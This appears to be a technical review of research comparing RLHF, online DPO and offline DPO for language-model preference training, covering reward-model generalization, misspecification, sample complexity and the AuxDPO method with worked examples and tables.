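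For this test, they took more prompts from the SFT dataset, had the SFT policy write new summaries, and labelled them with the reward model. This nearly tripled the training set without adding any human judgments. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. These gains could easily be noise, and they are tiny compared with the six-point gap between online and offline DPO.

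The test counts against the idea that imputed labels keep helping as their number grows, but it is weaker evidence about whether the first batch helps. The original online run had already ranked 25 summaries per prompt across the whole preference dataset, which may have been enough to get nearly everything that could be learned from the reward model. A stronger test would start with very few fresh samples and increase the number gradually.

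The additional summaries also all came from the SFT policy. If online training works by sampling from the policy as it changes, adding prompts with summaries from the starting policy wouldn't show it. Swamy and colleagues did sample from the offline DPO policy in other runs, but those don't settle the matter because the models had also trained for longer.

A third possibility is that the reward model's mistakes limit the win rate. More labels from the same reward model would repeat those mistakes, and the win rate would stay flat even if the policy became better at maximizing the learned reward. We can't distinguish this case from the others by win rate alone. Swamy and colleagues say that a computational benefit is hard to rule out conclusively, and claim only that it isn't the full explanation.

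If the benefit is computational, well-chosen old data might provide it too, and *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) reports that it can. The paper draws on prospect theory, a behavioural economics account of how people perceive gains, losses and probabilities. It proves that online sampling better approximates how people perceive what a model can produce, and that clipping in PPO and GRPO reproduces a bias in how people perceive probability. Liu and colleagues then trained selectively on offline data in a way that imitates this perception. The resulting models matched models trained online on tasks with and without checkable answers, and training ran up to six times faster. Tang and colleagues had less success with old data, but they trained on all their saved pairs.

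## Are separate reward models better judges than policies trained on the same data?

Separate reward models are usually better judges than policies trained on the same data, but only slightly. In the broadest comparison, separate reward models ranked unfamiliar pairs of responses correctly 66.3% of the time, and policies trained with DPO did so 63.5% of the time. Even a small difference could matter, because the accuracy of imputed labels depends on the judge that supplies them. If a reward model learns to judge more accurately than the policy does from the same comparisons, online training can transfer some of that accuracy to the policy without new human data.

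### Two ways to score a response

A policy trained with DPO can rank any two responses by their implicit rewards. For the beach post, the higher-ranked summary is the one whose probability has grown by the larger factor relative to the reference policy. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens. If a token is three times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy in the same context, it adds β·log 3 to the reward, while a token that has become less likely lowers it.

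An explicit reward model and a policy can use identical networks up to the final layer and be trained on the same data with the same loss. The reward model turns the prompt and the complete response into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that encodes much of the text's meaning. Its final layer multiplies these numbers by a list of weights and adds up the results to give one score. A policy instead computes a hidden representation before each token and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each possible next token its own score.

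Swamy and colleagues call a reward model local if it scores a response token by token and global if it scores the response as a whole. Researchers usually measure both kinds by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher reward, with 50% expected from guessing.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of judge from three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They used one preference dataset at a time, then tested each judge on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the three models:

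| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

On data similar to the training data, neither separate reward models nor DPO policies are better judges overall, and the reward model does better in 52% of individual comparisons. On unfamiliar data, the reward model does better in more than 90%. Poor tuning of DPO is unlikely to explain this gap, because Lin and colleagues tuned each kind of judge separately for accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

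The other datasets differ from the training data in several ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. In one test they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and evaluated on summaries of news articles. In another they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had versions of Llama 3 write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both tests. The second test is closer to online training, where the judge scores responses from a model that did not write the original data.

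The explicit reward model's advantage doesn't hold for every pair of training and test datasets. When the smallest model was trained on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward was about a percentage point more accurate than the explicit reward model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar. It was also more accurate on RewardBench (60.1% versus 56.3%). When trained on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model led on RewardBench by six to seven points.

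### Why wording affects the implicit reward more

A possible cause is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words of a response. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, reach this conclusion by working out how one training step on one pair changes the reward of a response outside the data. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the last layer learns. For an explicit reward model with a small learning rate η, the change is

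```
change in r(new) = η · g · ⟨h(new), h(winner) − h(loser)⟩
```

Here h is a response's hidden representation, and g is a positive weight that grows with the model's error on the pair. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point in a similar direction. A new response therefore gains reward if its representation resembles the winner's more than the loser's, even if it shares no words with either.

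Suppose labelers in the door example prefer green to red, and a developer later uses each judge to compare "emerald" with "crimson". Assume each colour is a single token. If pretraining has placed emerald near green and crimson near red, the explicit reward model ranks the new pair correctly. In the policy, each training step changes only the rows of the final matrix that belong to green and red. The implicit rewards for emerald and crimson therefore stay equal, and the policy does no better than chance at ranking them.

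In longer responses the policy can do worse than chance, because raising the probability of one word can lower that of others that fit in the same place. Suppose a policy starts its answer with "yes" 50% of the time, "sure" 40% and "no" 10%. A step that raises the score of "yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by 0.1 increases the probability of "yes" to 53% but reduces that of "sure" to 38%, although both words express agreement. Similarly, making the next word of the rejected response less likely can raise the probability of other words that could follow the same opening, including some used in other ways of disagreeing. Training can thus lower the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response and raise that of a paraphrase of the rejected one.

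Razin and colleagues prove a result for the simplest case, in which the hidden representations are fixed, every training response is one token long and both kinds of judge can fit the training pairs perfectly. On pairs of unseen tokens, the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate throughout training. The explicit reward model eventually ranks correctly every pair that is ranked correctly by a max-margin separator, the direction in representation space that divides winners from losers in the training data with the widest gap. The guarantee therefore depends on the representations. If pretraining had put emerald next to red, the explicit reward model would get the new pair wrong.

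The equivalence theorems allow this difference because many solutions are optimal, and gradient descent can reach a different one for each kind of model.

### Tests of the wording account

In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained every layer of four small language models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that agree and four rejected ones that disagree, then paraphrased all eight. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

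The words in only eight response texts are unusually easy to memorize, so the size of this effect is weak evidence about real datasets. Razin and colleagues also trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish, which changes the tokens but keeps most of the meaning. The explicit reward models were usually more accurate on these versions, and consistently more accurate on the unaltered test set. The implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code. Training on mathematical problems instead gave similar results, except that both kinds of judge were almost perfect on familiar data.

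The wording account predicts this pattern, but Lin and colleagues' results are more mixed. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, their smallest explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0%, against 71.7% for the implicit reward. When the training data came from Chatbot Arena instead, the implicit reward scored higher, 73.6% to 62.0%. The evidence that explicit reward models judge better is therefore more consistent when the wording changes than when the subject does.

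Razin and colleagues also examined a third kind of judge, a language model that is asked whether a response is good and whose probability of answering "Yes" is the reward. Their conclusions about explicit reward models also hold for this judge. A language model's probabilities can therefore work as a reward, and the weakness seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens.

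### Does a policy judge worse because it also has to write?

A rival explanation is that the policy serves as both writer and judge. Raising a response's implicit reward means making the policy more likely to write that response. If good responses are much harder to write than to recognize, the policy has a harder task than a reward model and might judge less well as a result.

Razin and colleagues prove that judging doesn't require this much. They consider tasks in which each response is either correct or incorrect, and call a judge a verifier if it scores every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one. A policy's implicit reward can meet this standard even if

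```
π(correct | x)  ≤  π_ref(correct | x) · exp(δ/β)
```

where each side refers to the total probability of all correct responses. With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A reference policy that finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts could become a perfect verifier while still finding one only about once in 45 million. The implicit reward measures change relative to the reference policy, so a response can earn a high reward and remain extremely unlikely.

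The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but training might not find it. To test this, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A computer can quickly check a proposed route, but no known method finds one efficiently in every network. They trained Pythia models with a billion parameters to score correct routes above incorrect ones. The policy's implicit reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit reward model on 98.0%, but the policy never wrote a correct route, even for networks from its training data.

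This is good evidence against the claim that a policy must learn to write correct answers before it can recognize them. It doesn't settle whether the policy needs more comparisons to become an equally good judge, which theorems about sample complexity address. The task also has an exact standard of correctness, unlike summaries or chat.

### A difference on familiar data

Swamy and colleagues find that reward models are better judges even without extrapolating to unfamiliar responses, so differences in extrapolation can't fully explain their advantage. They compared three judges on held-out human comparisons of Reddit summaries: the DPO policy's implicit reward, a local reward model with the same token-by-token form as DPO but no reference policy or regularization, and a global reward model. The scores below are likelihoods, which measure the probability a judge assigns to the choices people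 made. A judge that always predicts 50% scores 0.5.

| Judge | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Local, no reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Global | 0.593 | 0.610 |

They then tested the judges with best-of-N sampling, using up to 25 summaries per post from either the SFT policy or the offline DPO policy. GPT-4o again judged the results. With enough samples, the global reward model picked the best summaries, followed by the local model and then DPO, at both model sizes and for both sampling policies. The judges therefore ranked the same on new samples as on familiar data. Three judges can be ranked in only six ways, so a perfect match is weaker evidence than it would be with more judges, but it recurred in all four settings.

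Swamy and colleagues conclude that better generalization can't be the root cause, since something must already make the global model better on familiar data. The wording account can explain that advantage. Held-out summaries discuss the same kinds of things as the training summaries in different words, so a judge that recognizes meaning does better even on familiar data. Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that a reward function is simpler to learn than a policy, and their evidence is that small reward models worked well with large policies.

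Wording probably can't explain the whole difference in the table. The step from global to local introduces the token-by-token form and reduces performance by 0.026 for the smaller model and 0.012 for the larger. The step from local to DPO adds the reference policy and reduces performance more, by 0.041 and 0.053. These steps don't isolate their causes perfectly, because the local model also uses a smaller β than DPO.

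The training settings also differ. The global model had ten times the learning rate of the other two and half their batch size, so it took twice as many update steps in one pass through the data. Swamy and colleagues chose the low learning rate because it produced better DPO policies, but it may not be the best rate for training a judge. Likelihood also penalizes correct predictions made with low confidence, whereas accuracy doesn't. A judge that ranked every pair correctly, but always by a margin of 0.1, would have a likelihood of only 0.525. This may be one reason why Lin and colleagues, who measured accuracy and tuned for it, found no overall difference on familiar data. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the ranking, so it's stronger evidence that the global model judges summaries better.

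### Better judges and better writers

Tang and colleagues also find that separate models judge better. Their proxy preference models reached accuracies of about 70% to 90% on the training comparisons, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. The preference models were also more accurate on responses that the policy wrote during an online run. They may be more accurate partly because they read both responses together.

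Tang and colleagues found little correlation between how accurately offline policies classified comparisons and how well they wrote. Online policies wrote better than offline ones, but their accuracy on the original comparisons was mostly below 50%.

These findings seem to conflict only if accuracy means the same thing for a policy as for a separate judge. Accuracy on a fixed pair depends on which of two responses has gained more probability. Quality depends on where all the probability goes, and most of it may go to responses outside the data. In the door example, take a dataset that compares only red and green, a uniform reference policy and the original rewards, under which blue is best:

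| Policy (red, green, blue) | Ranks green above red? | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.45, 0.25) | yes | 0.59 |
| (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) | no | 1.07 |

The first policy has perfect accuracy on the dataset but receives slightly less reward than the reference policy. The second gets the only comparison wrong but nearly always generates the best answer.

Online training also gives a policy little practice at classifying old pairs, because each new batch contains responses from the updated policy. Tang and colleagues suggest that this constant change keeps a policy from becoming a good classifier of any fixed dataset, even as its probability shifts towards better responses. None of their policies could rank its own samples significantly better than chance. An optimal policy could, because it makes better responses more likely relative to the reference policy, so these policies were probably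 all far from optimal.

A separate judge affects the policy differently, because the policy trains on the judge's rankings of new responses. If the judge's quality matters, replacing it with a weaker one should reduce the benefit of online training. Lin and colleagues tested this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and UltraFeedback. After offline DPO, they ran two rounds of online DPO in which a judge picked the best and worst of eight new responses to each prompt. The judge was either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward of the offline DPO policy, both trained on the same comparisons. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% after offline DPO. It rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward model but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

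Both runs used fresh responses and the same loss, so the 2.7-point gap between them must come from the better judge, unless it is noise. Lin and colleagues report the result for one model and give no error estimates for the win rates. The online rounds also used new prompts, which may have contributed to the improvement in both runs. Still, this experiment comes closer than the accuracy tests to showing that a better judge leads to a better policy. But greater accuracy doesn't always help this much. Ivison and colleagues' stronger reward models did little to raise their policies' average scores.

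The size of the reward differences could matter too. Razin and colleagues find that explicit reward models separate good responses from bad ones by wider margins, relative to the spread of their scores. Earlier work linked such wider margins to faster reinforcement learning. This might help PPO, which trains on the scores themselves, but it can't explain Swamy and colleagues' results, because their online DPO uses only which response won and which lost.

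### Reward models also fail far from their data

The main objection to this account is that policies over-optimize reward models, which shouldn't happen if reward models generalized well. Swamy and colleagues raise this objection themselves and doubt that either kind of judge generalizes well.

The accuracy figures support them. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by about 10 points on average for the explicit reward models and about 13 for the implicit rewards. The shift in the data therefore reduced accuracy far more than the choice of judge did. Tang and colleagues also saw their preference models become less accurate during the online run, as the policy moved away from the responses the models were trained on. They suggest that this partly explains the over-optimization in their experiments.

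Tests on fixed pairs probably understate how easily a judge can be fooled, because nobody chose those pairs to fool it. During training, a policy moves towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including ones it overrates. Best-of-N sampling also selects for high scores, but with 25 samples it stays fairly close to the sampling policy. Swamy and colleagues' best-of-N results therefore show that the global reward model is the better judge near that policy, but they are weak evidence about responses much further from it.

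Online training needs only a reward model that stays more accurate than the policy's own implicit judgement on the responses the policy produces during training. Tang and colleagues' preference models became less accurate on responses from the online run, but they generally still judged those responses more accurately than either the online or the offline policy did.

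## Which route wins when the models cannot represent the truth?

A judge can be inaccurate because it has seen too few comparisons, or because no setting of its parameters would make it accurate. More data can fix only the first problem. The second is called misspecification. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in theory, RLHF has the advantage if only the policy is misspecified, and offline DPO has the advantage if only the reward model is. If both are misspecified, either route can win.

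### Four cases with unlimited data

Shi and colleagues assume that developers have infinitely many comparisons of the reference policy's responses and optimize exactly. Any difference between the routes then comes from what the models can represent. The researchers score each policy on the usual objective, the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the network express the optimal policy? | Result |
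|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | RLHF and DPO tie |
| yes | no | RLHF is never worse and sometimes better |
| no | yes | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| no | no | a tie if both models express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

A small example about the colour of the front door shows the difference in the second and third cases. Suppose green and blue are both good answers with a reward of 1, red is a bad answer with a reward of 0, and the reference policy is uniform. The policy has only one adjustable number, *x*. It gives green a score of *x*/2, blue a score of −*x*/2 and red a score of 0, and each colour's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The policy can favour green over blue or blue over green, but it can't favour both over red.

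The ideal policy would split its answers between green and blue, but no available policy can do that. With β at 0.1, the best available policy gives just one of those two answers 99.995% of the time and scores 0.890. RLHF finds it because the reward model has learned that red is worthless, and reinforcement learning searches the available policies for one that avoids red.

DPO leaves the policy uniform, with a score of 0.667. Labelers prefer green to red, which pushes *x* up, and blue to red just as strongly, which pushes *x* down by the same amount. They are evenly split between green and blue, which pulls *x* back to zero. The DPO loss penalizes a wrong prediction about green and blue even though choosing either one loses no reward. Shi and colleagues show that DPO stays at the uniform policy for every β, no matter how much better green and blue are than red.

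Fresh samples don't necessarily help. In a version of the example with rewards of 12 and 0, β at 1 and *x* limited to between −4 and 4, numerically calculated gradients show that online DPO also ends at the uniform policy. This is true even with a sampling scheme designed to bring the online DPO loss close to the true objective. The uniform policy scores 8.0, while the best available policy scores about 9.9. If the policy starts to favour green, it generates more green–red pairs, which push it further towards green, but the green–blue pairs push it back more strongly.

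This version of online DPO receives the true preferences for every new pair, whereas Swamy and colleagues' version receives imputed labels. Bad labels therefore can't be the cause of this version's failure. In the cases where it succeeds, online DPO with labels from a learned reward model may not do as well.

In the third case, the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must score red exactly halfway between green and blue. The same pushes now cancel inside the reward model, so it gives all three colours the same score. With no difference in reward to learn from, reinforcement learning leaves the policy uniform, which scores 0.667. DPO doesn't need the reward model, so it finds the ideal policy and scores 0.959. Online DPO with labels from this reward model would do no better than RLHF, because the labels would be random.

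### When both models are too limited

If both models are misspecified in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO fit the same reward function and tie, as in the equivalence theorem. Online DPO with true labels can beat both, as Shi and colleagues show with rewards of 24 for green, 12 for blue and 0 for red, again with β at 1 and *x* between −4 and 4. Offline DPO and RLHF reach a compromise *x* of about 1.5 and score about 15.6. In online DPO, green becomes more common in the samples, so green–red pairs increasingly dominate the training data and push *x* to its limit of 4, where the policy scores about 20.3.

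Imputed labels would remove this advantage. The offline DPO policy already reproduces the learned reward model's preferences exactly, so training on new labels from that model would not change it. Misspecification that affects both models equally therefore can't explain why online DPO with imputed labels beats offline DPO in practice.

When one model can express more than the other, the route with the more expressive model can win or lose, and Shi and colleagues construct examples of both. In one example, the reward model can express only a single function, which wrongly ranks green above blue. RLHF still beats DPO by 0.729 to 0.667, because favouring green happens to make red less likely. In another, a more expressive reward model fits the comparisons better but overestimates how bad red is, and the resulting policy is worse than DPO's by about 0.000005. These examples prove that no general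 ranking exists, but they don't show how often each outcome occurs or whether the difference would matter.

### Experiments with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter language model from 2019, on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset. An existing reward model for harmlessness served as the true judge. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and made a weak reward model by training only the last layers of the SFT model. All experiments used online DPO with exact preference probabilities from the true judge.

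| Policy | Reward used by RLHF | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| fully trained | true judge | RLHF, with a larger advantage as the rewards are scaled up |
| half frozen | true judge | RLHF |
| fully trained | weak reward model | online DPO |
| half frozen | weak reward model | online DPO |

The results match the theory, but they are limited evidence about learning from a fixed set of human comparisons. When RLHF won, its reward came directly from the true judge, which developers with human data can't use in this way. When online DPO won, it had the true judge's preferences for fresh responses, while RLHF had only a weak imitation of that judge. Better information could explain those wins regardless of what the policy could express.

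The RLHF runs also replaced PPO with a regression loss, which trains the policy so that differences in its implicit rewards match differences in reward. Shi and colleagues repeated the experiments with three random seeds and didn't tune the settings extensively. Freezing layers restricts a network, but nobody can check whether the unfrozen version can represent the optimal policy.

Shi and colleagues also use the theory to reinterpret an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues in which DPO beat PPO. They point out that the experiment's reward model started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three epochs. A weak reward model is a plausible reason for the result.

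If the online advantage came from limits on what policies can represent, it should shrink as policies grow, because larger networks can represent more. The evidence is mixed. The advantage shrank slowly as models grew in Tang and colleagues' experiments, but it hardly changed when Swamy and colleagues doubled the size of their models.

### Why a policy has more to learn than a reward model

A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to choose the first word before it knows how the response will end. The optimal policy can be written as a rule for each token:

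```
π*(token | text so far)  is proportional to  π_ref(token | text so far) · exp(q*(token) / β)

q*(token) = r*(complete response)                  if the token ends the response
q*(token) = β · log E[ exp(q*(next token) / β) ]   otherwise, with the next token drawn from π_ref
```

The value function q* measures how promising a response is after a given token. It depends on the reward and on how the reference policy tends to continue the response.

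Suppose every answer about the door is "dark" or "light" followed by a colour, and the reward is 1 for green and 0 for anything else. Suppose also that the reference policy writes "green" half the time after "dark" but only 1% of the time after "light". A reward model only has to check whether the second word is "green". But with β at 0.1, the optimal policy must raise the odds of "dark" against "light" by a factor of 50, even though dark green and light green are equally good answers. To choose the first word, it has to account for how likely the reference policy is to write "green" next.

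Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. This may be why developers can get good results from small reward models. They cite a 2022 system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

The final policy in RLHF must represent the same value function as a DPO policy, so using a reward model doesn't make a weak policy more expressive. It does change the data the policy learns that function from. DPO has to learn it from the human comparisons, while reinforcement learning can use as many samples as the developers can generate and score.

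### A task with a sparse reward

Even if both models can represent the truth, one may need more data to find it. Shi and colleagues show this with a task in which each response has two tokens. Each token has *d* numerical features. The reward is sparse because the first token's part of it depends on only *k* of that token's features, where *k* is much smaller than *d*.

A reward model needs only *k* nonzero weights for the first token. Training can find them efficiently by penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives most weights to zero. The policy's weights for the first token must also include the value of what usually follows, and the task is designed so that this value depends on all *d* features. Few of the policy's weights should be zero, so the same penalty doesn't help.

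After *n* comparisons, the errors satisfy

```
reward model:   at most of order   √(k · log d / n)
DPO:            at least of order  d / n
```

The error is the average squared mistake in the difference between two responses' rewards, taken over the pairs in the dataset. With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, the rates are:

| Comparisons | DPO, lower bound | Reward model, upper bound |
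|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.026 |

The two rates cross at about 14,500 comparisons. Below that number, the theorem shows that the reward model is better. Above it, the reward model's upper bound is higher than DPO's lower bound, so the theorem no longer shows this. DPO doesn't necessarily overtake the reward model, because an ordinary reward model without the penalty also has an error of order d/n at most.

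The range is narrower still for the quality of the final policy. The upper bound for RLHF is now proportional to the fourth root of k·log d/n, while the lower bound for DPO is still proportional to d/n. With the same numbers, and ignoring factors that depend on the geometry of the data, the two bounds cross at about 2,400 comparisons. The theorem also applies only when there are at least on the order of d comparisons, which is 1,000 here.

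The proof simplifies the task in other ways. Both learners start with the correct weights for the second token, and every response in the training data repeats the same token twice. The dense part of the policy's weights also depends only on the features and the reference policy, which the learner already has. Standard DPO doesn't calculate this part in advance, but a modified version could in principle do so and learn only the sparse remainder.

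Shi and colleagues used GPT-2-large to train explicit reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, labelled for either overall quality or safety. When data were scarce, the explicit reward models were more accurate than the DPO policies at judging responses. Sparse rewards would produce this pattern, but so would the tendency of DPO's implicit rewards to depend on exact wording. Also, if scarce data were the main cause of the online advantage, the gap should widen as the dataset shrinks. Swamy and colleagues instead found a roughly constant lead when they trained on smaller and smaller fractions of their data.

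### When unlimited data make the policy worse

In the first example with green, blue and red, DPO fails to improve the policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also produce a policy worse than the one it started from, even with unlimited data and exact optimization.

DPO provably selects the implicit reward that best predicts the labelers' preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. The weights don't matter if some available policy predicts every preference perfectly. Otherwise, no available policy can fit them all, and the pairs that occur most often have the most influence on the result.

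Their counterexample uses the same one-number policy, in which making green more likely makes blue less likely. This time the rewards are 0 for red, 1 for green and 2 for blue, so the uniform reference policy earns 1 on average. If nearly all the comparisons are between green and red, DPO learns to favour green over red, which makes blue less likely even though it is the best answer.

With β at 1, different datasets lead to these policies:

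| Training | Policy (red, green, blue) | Average reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost only green–red pairs | (0.24, 0.67, 0.09) | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, almost only green–blue pairs | (0.31, 0.19, 0.51) | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, almost only blue–red pairs | (0.12, 0.02, 0.87) | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | (0.31, 0.21, 0.48) | 1.17 | 1.11 |
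| RLHF with the true reward | (0.24, 0.09, 0.67) | 1.42 | 1.15 |

The labelers' preferences are the same in every DPO row, and only the number of times they compare each pair changes. Training mostly on blue and red gives the highest average reward, but it moves the policy so far from the reference that the objective is lower than with RLHF.

RLHF can't reduce the average reward if its reward model is accurate. The reference policy is one of the available policies and has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy that scores at least as well on the objective must earn at least as much reward. But a reward model with the same limitation as the policy couldn't represent the truth, and RLHF would then fail in the same way as DPO.

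The reference policy gives every colour a probability of 1/3, which satisfies Song and colleagues' condition of global coverage, so poor coverage isn't the cause here. Their guarantee for DPO also requires a small error in the implicit reward, and in this example that error stays large no matter how much data developers collect.

The harmful outcome depends on an unbalanced dataset. If developers sampled pairs from the uniform reference policy, each pair would appear equally often and DPO would raise the average reward to 1.17. The risk is therefore greater when developers reuse comparisons of responses from other models. Sampling from the current policy changes the balance of pairs during training, so online DPO may escape a bad compromise or end up in a different one.

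### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO to reduce the dependence on how often each pair appears. It adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset. These numbers can account for preferences that the policy can't express, and developers discard them after training.

Without a restriction, the auxiliary numbers could account for all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only adjustments that wouldn't change the best policy near the reference. In the example, adding the same bonus to green and blue doesn't change the best choice between them, because the policy can raise one only by lowering the other. The bonus can account for the preference for green over red, so the policy can learn that labelers prefer blue to green, no matter how many green–red comparisons there are.

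Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches the RLHF policy when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference. In the example, the two methods give almost the same policy when β is 10, but the average reward rises only from 1.00 to about 1.02. When β is 1, AuxDPO reaches 1.20 and RLHF reaches 1.42. AuxDPO removes the dependence on pair counts in this example, but it doesn't recover the RLHF policy exactly at moderate values of β.

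The tests of AuxDPO used Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. Before preference training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, the model scored 46.6% with DPO and about 52% with AuxDPO.

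Gopalan and colleagues also measured how often each model gave preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones, on MMLU-Pro and on the second version of RewardBench. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. But IPO, another offline method, beat AuxDPO when they trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro.

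If misspecification is what hurts DPO, AuxDPO should help most when the policy is very limited. A further test restricted training to the last block of layers, or to a small set of added weights in that block. AuxDPO did much better than DPO in both settings, which supports the misspecification explanation. AuxDPO's extra numbers might also help in other ways, for instance by absorbing noisy labels. None of these experiments includes PPO or another form of RLHF, so they don't show how much of the online advantage AuxDPO recovers.

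### How the measure of success changes the ranking

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two routes by a different standard. They measure how far a policy's true reward falls below the highest possible reward, without subtracting a KL penalty. Their rewards and policies are simple functions of *d_R* and *d_P* features respectively. If both models can represent the truth and optimization is exact, the shortfalls after *n* comparisons are of order

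```
RLHF:   β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref)  +  √(d_R / n)
DPO:    β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref)  +  d_P / (β · n)
```

where π_best is the policy with the highest true reward. These formulas leave out constants and factors for how well the comparisons cover the features.

The first term appears because both methods optimize an objective with a KL penalty, while Nika and colleagues' measure ignores the penalty. In the original door example, the optimal policy, which both methods are designed to find, falls short by 0.319 on this measure because always answering blue would earn that much more reward.

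The remaining terms depend on the amount of data. With 1,000 features for each model and β at 0.1, the rates after 10,000 comparisons are 0.32 for RLHF and 1.0 for DPO. They are equal at 100,000 comparisons. After a million, RLHF's rate is 0.032 and DPO's is 0.010, which favours DPO.

But β doesn't have to stay fixed. RLHF can set it to zero, which removes the first term, whereas DPO can't because its second term would grow without limit. The best β for DPO is of order √(d_P/n), and its total shortfall is then of the same order. The main remaining difference is the number of features each model needs, so RLHF has the advantage if rewards need fewer features than policies.

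RLHF's freedom to choose β counts as an advantage only because the measure has no KL penalty. Shi and colleagues include the penalty because it is part of the goal both methods share, and this makes β a fixed part of the problem. Developers may still care more about response quality than about distance from a reference policy, which is a reason to leave the penalty out of the measure. However, removing it during training makes RLHF rely more on the learned reward being accurate far from the data.

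Nika and colleagues also consider a reward model that can't represent the true reward. This gives RLHF an additional error that more data can't remove, while lowering β as the dataset grows can reduce DPO's additional error. The result agrees with the case where Shi and colleagues find that DPO does better, because both analyses assume that the policy can represent the optimum. If it can't, lowering β may not help. In the example where green and blue are equally good, DPO leaves the policy uniform at every β.

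## Does reinforcement learning help because checking is easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues think reinforcement learning helps because checking is easier than writing, at least for tasks in which a good judge is simpler than a good writer. They argue that a reward model can learn what people want from fewer comparisons than a policy needs, and that using the reward model to train the policy with reinforcement learning lets the policy learn from fewer comparisons too. The hypothesis fits all their results, and they find less evidence against it than against its rivals. But other explanations fit most of the same results, and the experiments don't measure how complex the reward or the policy is.

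### From simple rewards to better policies

Finding a solution is often harder than checking one. Most people can check a completed Sudoku grid in a minute or two, but filling one in may take an hour. Most computer scientists believe a formal version of this claim, the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly. Swamy and colleagues apply the idea to preference training by treating the reward model as a checker and the policy as a writer. Their argument has four steps:

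1. The reward behind people's preferences is simpler than the policy that is optimal for it. By "simpler" they mean, for example, that a circuit with fewer layers can compute it.
2. Neural networks need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both.
3. Training a reward model on the comparisons therefore finds a fairly simple reward that explains them.
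4. Reinforcement learning finds a policy that is optimal for this reward. The two stages together consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to choose among all the policies that the network can represent.

Swamy and colleagues use a maze to explain why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a maze has 100 squares and a learner knows its layout but not which square holds the prize. A policy assigns one of four directions to each square, so there are 4^100, or about 10^60, policies. But there are only 100 places for the prize, and once the learner knows the place, a computer can work out the best direction from every square. A comparison between two routes provides at most one bit of information, so finding the prize's location takes at least seven comparisons, while picking out one policy among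 10^60 takes at least 200.

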